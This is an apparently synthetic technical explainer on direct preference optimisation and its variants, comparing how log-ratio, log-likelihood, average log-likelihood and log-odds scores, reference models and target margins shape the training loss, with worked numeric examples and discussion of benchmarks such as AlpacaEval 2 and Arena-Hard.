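# Choice of preference score in direct preference optimisation: log-ratios, odds and reference models

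## Preference pairs, response probabilities and scores

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses to it, one of which a person or another model judged better. Training raises the better response's score relative to the worse one's, and these scores come from the probabilities that the language model itself gives the responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high reward. DPO replaces both steps with an ordinary classification loss.

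Researchers have since published many variants of DPO, and much of the difference between them is in how they score a response. DPO compares the model's probability for a response with the probability from a frozen earlier copy of the model. Other methods use only the current model, scoring a response by its log-probability, its average log-probability per token, or its odds. The formulas differ by only a few symbols, but for the same pair of responses, the model may already rank the preferred one higher under one score and lower under another.

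### The probability of a whole response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a complete response y is the product of those next-token probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

log πθ(y|x) = log πθ(y₁|x) + log πθ(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log πθ(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

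Here πθ is the model with parameters θ, and the sum is the sequence log-probability, or log-likelihood, of the response. Logs are needed in practice because the products of token probabilities are tiny. An ordinary 20-token response with a log-likelihood of −24 has a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. Its average log-probability per token is −1.2, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.30.

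A response's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. No token has a probability above one, so each further token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, and a long response usually has a much lower log-likelihood than an equally fluent short one. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average log-likelihood and removes most of this effect. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the exponential of this average is not strictly a probability.

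Preference training normally starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on prompts with example responses to maximise log πθ(y|x). Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the usual implementation, which runs the model over the prompt and response as one sequence and sets the loss on the prompt tokens to zero so that only the response counts. SFT learns only by imitation and cannot make use of bad responses, but skipping it seems to be a mistake. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, tried DPO directly on the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and found that it learned nothing from the feedback without SFT.

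A frozen copy of the SFT model usually serves as the reference model, πref, while the copy that continues to train is the policy, πθ.

### From a preference to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). Annotators can also rate responses on a scale or rank a whole list, but pairs are among the simplest and most common forms of feedback. A pair records which response was better, but not by how much.

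Something has to connect that bare choice to a number. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88, so the weaker response is still sometimes preferred, much as it is with real annotators. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt.

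To fit such a model to data, one maximises the probability of the observed choices, or equivalently minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). RLHF trains its reward model this way. DPO keeps the loss and puts in place of r a quantity computed from the policy, β log(πθ(y|x) / πref(y|x)), which Rafailov and colleagues derive from the RLHF objective and call an implicit reward. Later methods put other quantities in the same slot, and many of them fit one template:

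loss = −log σ(β × (s_w − s_l) − γ)

The score s is a number computed from a response's probability, and s_w − s_l is the score gap. The factor β scales this gap, and the loss falls below its break-even value of 0.69 only when the scaled gap exceeds the target margin γ. DPO has no target margin, while SimPO, which uses average log-likelihood as its score, has a positive one.

The slope of this loss explains why the score matters during training. Its size with respect to the gap is β × σ(γ − β × gap), which is close to β when the gap is very negative, half of β when β × gap equals γ, and close to zero when the gap is large and positive. The same pair can therefore have little effect on training under a score that orders it correctly by a wide margin, and a strong effect under a score that orders it wrongly.

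### Score, loss and data

Papers tend to present a method as a package with a name, and the package mixes decisions that one could take separately.

The score is a function of the response's probability. The loss is computed from the scores, and it can change while the score stays the same. IPO uses the same log-ratio as DPO but replaces the sigmoid loss with a squared error, (gap − 1/(2β))², which penalises a gap for being too large as well as too small. SLiC-HF changes both the score and the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using plain log-likelihoods, a hinge loss that falls to zero when the gap reaches a fixed size, and an added SFT term. If SLiC-HF beat DPO in an experiment, the hinge loss or the SFT term could be the reason, so the result would be weak evidence about plain log-likelihoods.

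To build the training data, researchers also choose which model writes the responses, who compares them, and how to form the pairs. A published comparison isolates the effect of the score only if the loss and the data stay fixed.

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, whatever the gap. Gorbatovski and colleagues class DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO as pairwise, and APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT as pointwise. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds as the score, so the choice of score does not determine which type of loss is used.

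Two pairs of scores with the same gap can have different pointwise losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the pointwise loss for ASFT with a scale factor as −log σ(β s_w) − log σ(−β s_l). With β = 1, scores of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give a loss of 1.32, nearly all of it because the chosen response's score is below zero. Scores of +3 and −2 give 0.18. The gap is 5 in both cases, so the pairwise loss is 0.007 for each.

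### Two worked pairs

The first pair has a chosen response of 20 tokens and a rejected response of 40. The reference model gives them log-likelihoods of −24 and −40. After some training, the policy gives −25 and −46.

Four scores cover most of the methods in use. The reference log-ratio is log πθ(y|x) − log πref(y|x). The summed log-likelihood is log πθ(y|x), and the average log-likelihood is that sum divided by the number of tokens in the response. The log-odds score is log p − log(1 − p), where p is the exponential of the average log-likelihood. For p = 0.30, the score is log(0.30/0.70), or about −0.85.

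| Score | Chosen and rejected, before | Gap before | Chosen and rejected, after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-ratio | 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 and −6 | +5 |
| Summed log-likelihood | −24 and −40 | +16 | −25 and −46 | +21 |
| Average log-likelihood | −1.20 and −1.00 | −0.20 | −1.25 and −1.15 | −0.10 |
| Log-odds | −0.84 and −0.54 | −0.30 | −0.91 and −0.77 | −0.14 |

Before training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so the reference log-ratio is zero for every response and the gap (chosen minus rejected) is zero for every pair. In the example pair, the summed log-likelihood is already 16 higher for the chosen response, mainly because the rejected response is twice as long. The rejected response is more probable per token, so the average log-likelihood and the log-odds are both higher for it. Training increases all four gaps, but the gaps in average log-likelihood and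 log-odds remain negative. The chosen response becomes less probable during training, and the gaps increase because the rejected response's log-likelihood falls further.

These differences directly affect the loss. With no margin and β = 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used for DPO, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.47 when the score is the reference log-ratio. With the summed log-likelihood, the loss is only 0.18 before the first update, which leaves little to reduce. With the average log-likelihood, the loss would stay at about 0.70 throughout, because gaps of a tenth or two are too small to change it much at this β. The same β therefore has different effects with different scores, and a fair comparison has to tune it for each one.

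Both responses in the second pair have 20 tokens. The chosen and rejected responses have log-likelihoods of −27 and −24 under the reference model, and −26.5 and −25 under the trained policy. Because the lengths are equal, averaging only scales the gap down. The summed gap goes from −3 to −1.5, the average gap from −0.15 to −0.075, and the log-odds gap from −0.21 to −0.10, so all three scores still rank the rejected response higher after training. The reference log-ratio gap goes from 0 to +1.5, which ranks the chosen response higher, even though the policy is still about four and a half times more likely to produce the rejected one.

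A policy can be said to have learned a preference if training has raised the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, or only if the better response is now the more probable of the two. The second definition also requires choosing whether to measure probability per response or per token. The arithmetic doesn't determine which definition is correct, so a method needs to justify the one its score assumes.

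### The data and tests behind the experiments

Much of the experimental work on these scores uses one training dataset, *UltraFeedback*. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 instructions, each with four responses from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The responses average about 305 tokens, so log-likelihoods in real training are far more negative than those in the worked pairs.

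UltraFeedback originally contained four rated responses to each prompt. Tunstall and colleagues turned these into pairs by taking the response with the highest mean score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They didn't always reject the worst response because they wanted variety and a harder task. The resulting set has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

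No human chose between these responses. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on this dataset as distillation from more capable models rather than learning directly from human feedback. The labels still partly reflect human preferences. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback agreed with human choices 66.8 per cent of the time, averaged over four other datasets, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

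Most comparisons test models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fairly simple English instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of picking the tested model's response. This rate is easy to inflate by changing the prompt. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9 per cent when it was asked to be concise and 64.3 per cent when it was asked to be detailed.

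Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two responses and the instruction's difficulty, then set the length term to zero. With the same prompts, the win rate now ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6. The correction matters here because some preference scores divide by length and others do not, and a score that encourages long responses would gain on the raw win rate for that reason alone. The correction can fail, though. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the regression needs both long and short responses from a model to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval does not check that both are present.

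Arena-Hard is the more difficult test. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) selected 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from an earlier GPT-4, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. The plain version does not correct for length, and an instruction to answer in more detail raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score from 44.5 to 53.5. The gain disappeared after a correction for length and formatting.

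Using a language model as the judge makes such tests cheap, at about $10 to $20 per model, but limits what can be concluded from a win. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did and Anthropic's Claude models lower. A model trained on UltraFeedback has also learned from GPT-4's ratings before another GPT-4 model grades it, so part of any gain may be a closer match to how GPT-4 models rate responses.

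The tests track human votes well when the models differ widely. Dubois and colleagues report that length-controlled AlpacaEval reaches a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena over 38 models. Experiments on preference scores require finer distinctions, because they compare versions of a single model that differ only in how they were trained. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a raw win rate near 50 per cent can reach about 1.8 points, so a lead of a point or two for one score over another is weak evidence that it is better.

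## The log-likelihood ratio against a reference model

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO's score, log πθ(y|x) − log πref(y|x), algebraically from the objective that RLHF already used. The policy's own log-likelihood would also work as a score, so the argument for including the reference model depends on the premises of that derivation.

In RLHF, developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

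where E is the average over prompts and over responses generated by the policy. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ πref) = E[log π(y|x) − log πref(y|x)], with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is therefore the average reference log-ratio over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. It rises far more when the policy adopts responses that are rare under the reference model than when it drops responses that are common under it. If the policy always gives one response, and the reference model gives it half the time, the KL is log 2, or 0.69. If that response instead has a log-likelihood of −24 under the reference model, like the chosen response in the first worked pair, the KL is 24.

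The objective includes the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of KL divergence.

### From the objective to the score

For one prompt, the objective is the average of r − β log(π/πref) over the policy's responses. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/πref) − r/β, and both terms fit into one logarithm:

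log [ π(y|x) / (πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The denominator is the reference model's probability, weighted up for responses with high reward. Its values don't sum to one over all responses, but dividing by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the optimum. (With another divergence in the objective, similar steps lead to a different function of the likelihood.)

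Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and Z is 2.79. The optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β weakens the penalty and raises the best response's probability to 0.80.

Taking logs of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

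In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 1.03.

For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. A preference pair makes it unnecessary. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Rafailov and colleagues put it into the Bradley-Terry formula, replace the unknown optimum π* with the trainable policy πθ, and maximise the probability of the recorded choices:

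loss = −log σ(β log(πθ(y_w|x) / πref(y_w|x)) − β log(πθ(y_l|x) / πref(y_l|x)))

In the first worked pair, with β = 0.1, the log-ratios after training are −1 and −6, so the implicit rewards are −0.1 and −0.6. Their difference is 0.5, which gives a loss of −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, down from −log σ(0) = 0.693 before training. The partition function also cancels for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole lists.

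### Rewards that differ only by a shift

DPO does not recover β log Z(x), so it does not recover the original reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this does not matter for the objective, because equivalent rewards, which differ only by a function of the prompt, have the same optimal policy and the same preference probabilities. Adding a function f(x) to every reward multiplies each weight exp(r/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy's probabilities do not change. In the three-response example, rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would give the same probabilities as 0, 1 and 2.

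Rafailov et al. also prove that if β > 0 and the reference model gives every response some probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/πref). This member has Z(x) = 1, and in the example its rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Rewards of DPO's form can therefore represent every pattern of preferences that Bradley-Terry allows, provided that π can be any distribution.

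Implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts, because each prompt has its own shift. A response with a reward of 0.5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with −0.5 on another. The theorem also holds for every reference model that meets its condition, so it gives no reason to prefer the SFT model to another that does. The reason to use the SFT model has to be that we want the KL penalty to keep the policy near it.

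### The gradient and its weight

Writing s for the reference log-ratio, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β × σ(β s_l − β s_w) × [∇ log πθ(y_w|x) − ∇ log πθ(y_l|x)]

A training step moves the parameters against this gradient, in the direction that raises the chosen response's log-likelihood relative to the rejected one's. The sigmoid weights each pair. The slope of the loss is β times this weight, and it is steepest for pairs in the wrong order. On the first worked pair, the weight is 0.50 before training and 0.38 after. If the log-ratios had moved the wrong way, to a gap of −5, the weight would be 0.62.

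The reference model is frozen, so its log-likelihoods have no gradient and drop out of the square bracket. The bracket would be the same if the score were the summed log-likelihood. The reference model affects the gradient only through the weight, by changing how much each pair contributes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

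Rafailov et al. also tested how well DPO optimises the RLHF objective when the true reward is known. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the text was. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed six pairs from each set. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence from the reference model than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. The experiment supports the derivation, but under favourable conditions, because the responses were short and sampled from the same SFT model that served as the reference.

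### Near-certain preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider DPO's derivation when one response is always preferred to another. Bradley-Terry can give a probability of 1 only if the reward difference is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β, so the penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference model has no effect on that pair.

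Few real preferences are unanimous, but finite data can make them look so. If 80 per cent of people prefer one response, three independent annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With only one label per pair, the observed preference is always 100 per cent. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, without reaching a minimum. The weight falls below 0.01 once the scaled gap reaches 5, but never reaches zero.

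RLHF trains its reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss as DPO, so it should have the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

Their analysis starts from a more general objective, which maximises the average of some function Ψ of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of winning a comparison. This function has no upper limit and grows steeply near q = 1, so raising the probability of winning from 0.99 to 0.9933 adds as much to it as raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.60.

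IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead. The reward for a response becomes its probability of beating an alternative drawn from the distribution that supplied the data. That reward lies between 0 and 1, so no preference can overwhelm the penalty. The algebra for the optimal policy stays the same, and the reference log-ratio gap between two responses should equal the difference in their winning probabilities divided by β. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for β.)

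Nobody observes those winning probabilities directly, so IPO fits the gap to the recorded labels. A pair in its recorded order has the label 1 and a target gap of 1/β. The same pair in reverse order has the label 0 and a target of 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives IPO's loss, apart from a constant:

(s_w − s_l − 1/(2β))²

On the first worked pair with β = 0.1, IPO's target for the gap is 5. The gap grows from 0 to 5 during training, so the IPO loss falls from 25 to zero and training on the pair would stop. The DPO loss at the same point is 0.474, and minimising it would widen the gap further.

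The comparison with IPO shows that only the sigmoid loss in DPO's derivation depends on the Bradley-Terry preference model. The link between a reward and its optimal policy holds for any reward, and so does the cancellation of Z(x). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also note that DPO and RLHF share an optimum under more general conditions than a perfect Bradley-Terry fit. So when preferences are near-certain, DPO and RLHF can share a bad optimum.

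The objection concerns the minimum of the loss, and training normally stops well before reaching it. In the film-review experiment, the classifier's rating decided every pair, so the labels were deterministic, yet DPO still combined high reward with low KL. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can reduce the problem. Their experiments comparing IPO with DPO use simple examples with a few actions rather than language models.

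IPO also constrains the policy less than its objective suggests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio, but does not keep either probability close to its reference value. Log-ratios of −101 and −106 would give the same zero loss as −1 and −6.

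### Annotators who disagree

Bradley-Terry also assumes that a single reward underlies all the choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) studies a population made up of several types of people, each with their own reward. Even if every type follows Bradley-Terry exactly, their pooled choices generally do not. With unlimited data, DPO orders responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to an alternative drawn from the dataset. It does not maximise the average reward over the types, which would be a natural aim.

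The two orders can differ. In one of their examples, equal numbers of three types of annotator judge summaries. The first type gives rewards of 0, 1 and 4 to a short, a medium and a long summary. The second gives 4, 1 and 0, and the third gives 0, 1 and 0. The short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and the medium one has an average of 1. Yet the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of comparisons with either of the others, because two of the three types slightly prefer it each time. The DPO loss therefore assigns the highest implicit reward to a summary that only one type ranks first, and by a small margin. Bradley-Terry choices carry some information about the strength of a preference, but pooling the annotators loses much of it.

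The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In a second example, two responses appear equally often and a third appears rarely. Raising the third's share from 2 to 4 per cent reverses how DPO ranks the first two. More data would not help, since the result already assumes unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey of 5,101 Americans about buying electric vehicles. A moderate change in how often each answer served as the alternative changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

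IPO has this problem too, because its reward is the Borda count by definition. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimal policy as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, the sampling distribution and the reference model. IPO's stated objective at least includes the dependence on sampling, whereas the sampling distribution doesn't appear in DPO's derivation and matters there only because the single-reward premise has failed.

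A better loss can't fix this by itself either, because Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous choices don't contain enough information to learn the average reward. They can correct for this approximately if each label comes with another from the same annotator. Liu and colleagues list several methods that model groups explicitly, including EM-DPO, which learns the mix of preference types and a response strategy for each.

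### When the model cannot represent the optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derive π* by searching over every possible probability distribution. A language model has a finite number of parameters, and changing them for one response changes the probabilities of others, so the model may be unable to represent π*.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO finds in that case. The model can express only a limited set of implicit rewards. If the true reward, up to a shift, is in that set, DPO recovers the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise it finds the reward in the set whose predicted preferences fit best, weighting each pair of responses by how often the dataset compares it. RLHF also uses a limited model, but it scores each candidate policy by its average reward and KL divergence, so comparison frequencies do not affect its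 objective once the reward model is accurate.

Their counterexample has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first response's probability always lowers that of the second, which is the best response. The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first response's reward is higher by 1, so DPO raises θ until the implicit reward gap, βθ, is also 1. With β = 10, this means θ = 0.1. The best response's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97.

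In this setting RLHF would move θ the other way, to about −0.05, and raise the average reward to 1.02. DPO would also reach −0.05 if the comparisons were mainly between the first and second responses. Both cases have unlimited correct labels and a perfect optimiser, and differ only in how often each comparison appears.

A one-parameter policy is an extreme case. Language models have billions of parameters, though they also have far more possible responses, and the proof does not show how far DPO misses the optimum in practice. Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence from AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds a trainable number to each response's implicit reward to absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty restricts these numbers to adjustments that would not change the RLHF solution. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4 per cent of the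 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. After training on UltraFeedback, it reached 27.1 per cent with DPO, 31.7 with IPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. The gain is large, but the two extra numbers per pair could also absorb noise in the labels, so the result does not establish the cause.

### Responses that the pairs do not cover

The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over responses that the policy itself generates. DPO generates no responses during training and compares the policy with the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose a reference model gives two equally good responses a probability of almost one half each and a third response a probability of one in a billion. A dataset sampled from this model will contain only the first two. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has a log-ratio gap of zero between the first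 two, just as the reference model does. Its DPO loss is therefore the same as the reference model's, even though its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.75.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) generalise this in *The Importance of Online Data* using coverage. Global coverage means that π(y|x)/πref(y|x) is at most some constant C for every policy and response. If it fails, a policy's implicit reward can closely match the true reward on the reference model's responses even though the policy's KL is infinite, which makes its RLHF objective value minus infinity. They prove a similar result for IPO. If global coverage holds and the implicit reward has an average squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C√ε.

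Language models give every response some probability, so C is finite if responses have a maximum length, but it is too large for the guarantee to have much practical value. If some policy can produce a response with a reference log-likelihood of −24 every time, C must be at least about 26 billion, and real responses are often far less probable under the reference model.

RLHF only needs the ratio to stay bounded for policies within a certain KL of the reference model. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL cannot exceed 2R/β. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward is a log-ratio and can be arbitrarily large on responses outside the data. RLHF's advantage may still be smaller than this suggests, because Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be exponentially large even for policies with a modest KL.

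The theoretical equivalence often claimed between DPO and RLHF requires the implicit reward to be correct for every prompt and response, whereas supervised training can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the data. Without coverage, DPO can learn the relative probabilities of the compared responses correctly without determining how much probability the policy gives to all other responses.

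Gopalan and colleagues reply that global coverage isn't sufficient either. In their example with three responses, C = 3 and DPO still makes the policy worse. This does not contradict the theorem of Song and colleagues, because the theorem assumes a small reward error, which a policy that cannot express the true reward may never achieve. Gopalan and colleagues also question whether DPO training would ever reach the bad policy in the earlier proof, which shows only that such a policy exists.

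Papers also disagree about whether DPO can make a good response more likely when it is missing from the data. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO has no mechanism for this, however low the loss. The loss indeed contains no term for the missing response. But a language model's responses share parameters, and Song and colleagues construct a linear example in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the observed pairs and correctly raises that of a better response that never appeared. Without shared parameters, the freed probability can just as easily go to a bad response.

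Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on new responses from the policy, which need no labels. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, over three random seeds. HyPO lowered the KL from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 28.4 to 30.7 per cent. The drop in KL is more direct evidence for their argument, because DPO's score is already supposed to constrain the KL. Other researchers let the policy generate new responses and collect preferences on those. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves learning guarantees for this approach that, like those for RLHF, require only local coverage.

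## The reference model as a margin on each pair

DPO's score gap contains four log-likelihoods, two from the policy and two from the reference model. They can be grouped by model instead of by response:

s_w − s_l = [log πθ(y_w|x) − log πθ(y_l|x)] − [log πref(y_w|x) − log πref(y_l|x)] = Δθ − Δref

The policy gap, Δθ, is the log-likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy. The reference gap, Δref, is the same difference under the reference model. The DPO loss becomes

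loss = −log σ(βΔθ − βΔref)

This fits the earlier template, −log σ(β × gap − γ), with summed log-likelihood as the score and βΔref as the target margin. DPO can therefore be described as scoring responses by the policy's log-likelihoods alone and setting a different target margin for each pair. The reference model is frozen, so Δref is a fixed number for each pair, which a developer could compute before training. The reference model affects the loss only through Δref, so if its log-likelihoods for both responses were 10 lower, training on that pair would be the same.

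In the first worked pair, Δref is −24 − (−40) = +16, so the loss falls below 0.69 only once the policy gap exceeds 16. In the second pair, Δref is −3, so the loss is already below 0.69 at a policy gap of −2.9, where the rejected response is still about 18 times as likely as the chosen one.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the policy gap that perfect training would reach. If a share q of raters prefers the chosen response, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum is

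Δθ = Δref + (1/β) × log(q / (1 − q))

With β = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the second term is 13.9, and the second pair would end with a policy gap of +10.9. With q = 0.55, the term is only 2.0 and the gap would end at −1.0, so the rejected response would still be more likely at the optimum. A smaller β would make such cases rarer.

### Other methods in the same form

Several methods without a reference model differ from DPO mainly in the margin on each pair. CPO uses the summed log-likelihood with no margin and adds an SFT term. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses the average log-likelihood and the same positive margin for every pair. AlphaDPO computes a margin for each pair from both the policy and the reference model.

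| Method | Score | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Summed log-likelihood | βΔref |
| CPO | Summed log-likelihood | 0 |
| SimPO | Average log-likelihood | γ, a constant |
| AlphaDPO | Average log-likelihood | γ plus a term that grows with Δθ − Δref |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, argue that SimPO is a special case of DPO with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary as the reference model. A constant margin makes the reference gap the same for every pair, but a uniform distribution would not produce SimPO's margin. With a vocabulary of V tokens, it gives a response of n tokens a log-likelihood of −n log V. The reference gap then depends on the lengths of the two responses, and is +235 for the first worked pair if V is 128,000. Averaging over tokens instead gives −log V for every response, so the gap is always zero. Wu and colleagues reply that chosen and rejected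 responses have different selection probabilities because a reward model has scored them. But that is a fact about the labels, and the uniform distribution contains no information about them.

AlphaDPO replaces the reference model with a quantity proportional to U × (πθ/πref)^α, where U is the uniform distribution and α sets the strength of the second factor. Substituting this into the DPO loss gives a target margin of γ + αβ(Δθ − Δref). AlphaDPO treats the margin as a constant when computing the gradient, so an update cannot lower the loss by shrinking the margin. The final version also rescales β(Δθ − Δref) to mean zero and standard deviation one over the training set, and uses average log-likelihoods for the score. Setting α = 0 gives SimPO.

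AlphaDPO does not align with DPO at α = 1, although Wu and colleagues say it does. Before the rescaling, subtracting the margin from βΔθ at α = 1 leaves βΔref − γ, whereas DPO has βΔθ − βΔref, so the reference gap has the opposite sign. For a given policy gap, a pair with a very negative Δref has a small weight in DPO and a large one in AlphaDPO. Wu and colleagues report that AlphaDPO beats both DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 with three base models, with a length-controlled win rate of up to 58.7 per cent. Because the sign is reversed, this result is not evidence for restoring part of DPO's margin to SimPO.

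### Ranking by score and ranking by likelihood

After training, the second worked pair has a score gap of +1.5 and a policy gap of −1.5, so DPO's score and the policy's likelihood rank the two responses in opposite orders.

The margin's effect on training depends on β. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient is 0.46, compared with 0.54 if the margin were zero. At β = 1, the weights are 0.18 and 0.82, so DPO gives little weight to a pair that a method without a reference model would still treat as badly misranked.

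Two accuracy measures follow from the two rankings. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with Δθ > Δref, and ranking accuracy is the share with Δθ ≥ 0. Chen and colleagues derive the loss that DPO must reach on a pair before its likelihood ranking is correct. Write c for −Δref, which is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(Δθ + c)), and it falls steadily as Δθ rises. Setting Δθ = 0 therefore gives the threshold:

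the ranking is correct if and only if loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

For the second pair with β = 0.1, c is 3 and the threshold is 0.554. Training has lowered the loss from 0.693 to only 0.621, so the ranking is still wrong. For the first pair, c is −16, and the ranking would stay correct even if the loss rose to 1.78. The threshold drops quickly as c grows. If both responses have an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the chosen one is 20 tokens longer, c is 24 and the loss has to fall to 0.087 before the ranking becomes correct.

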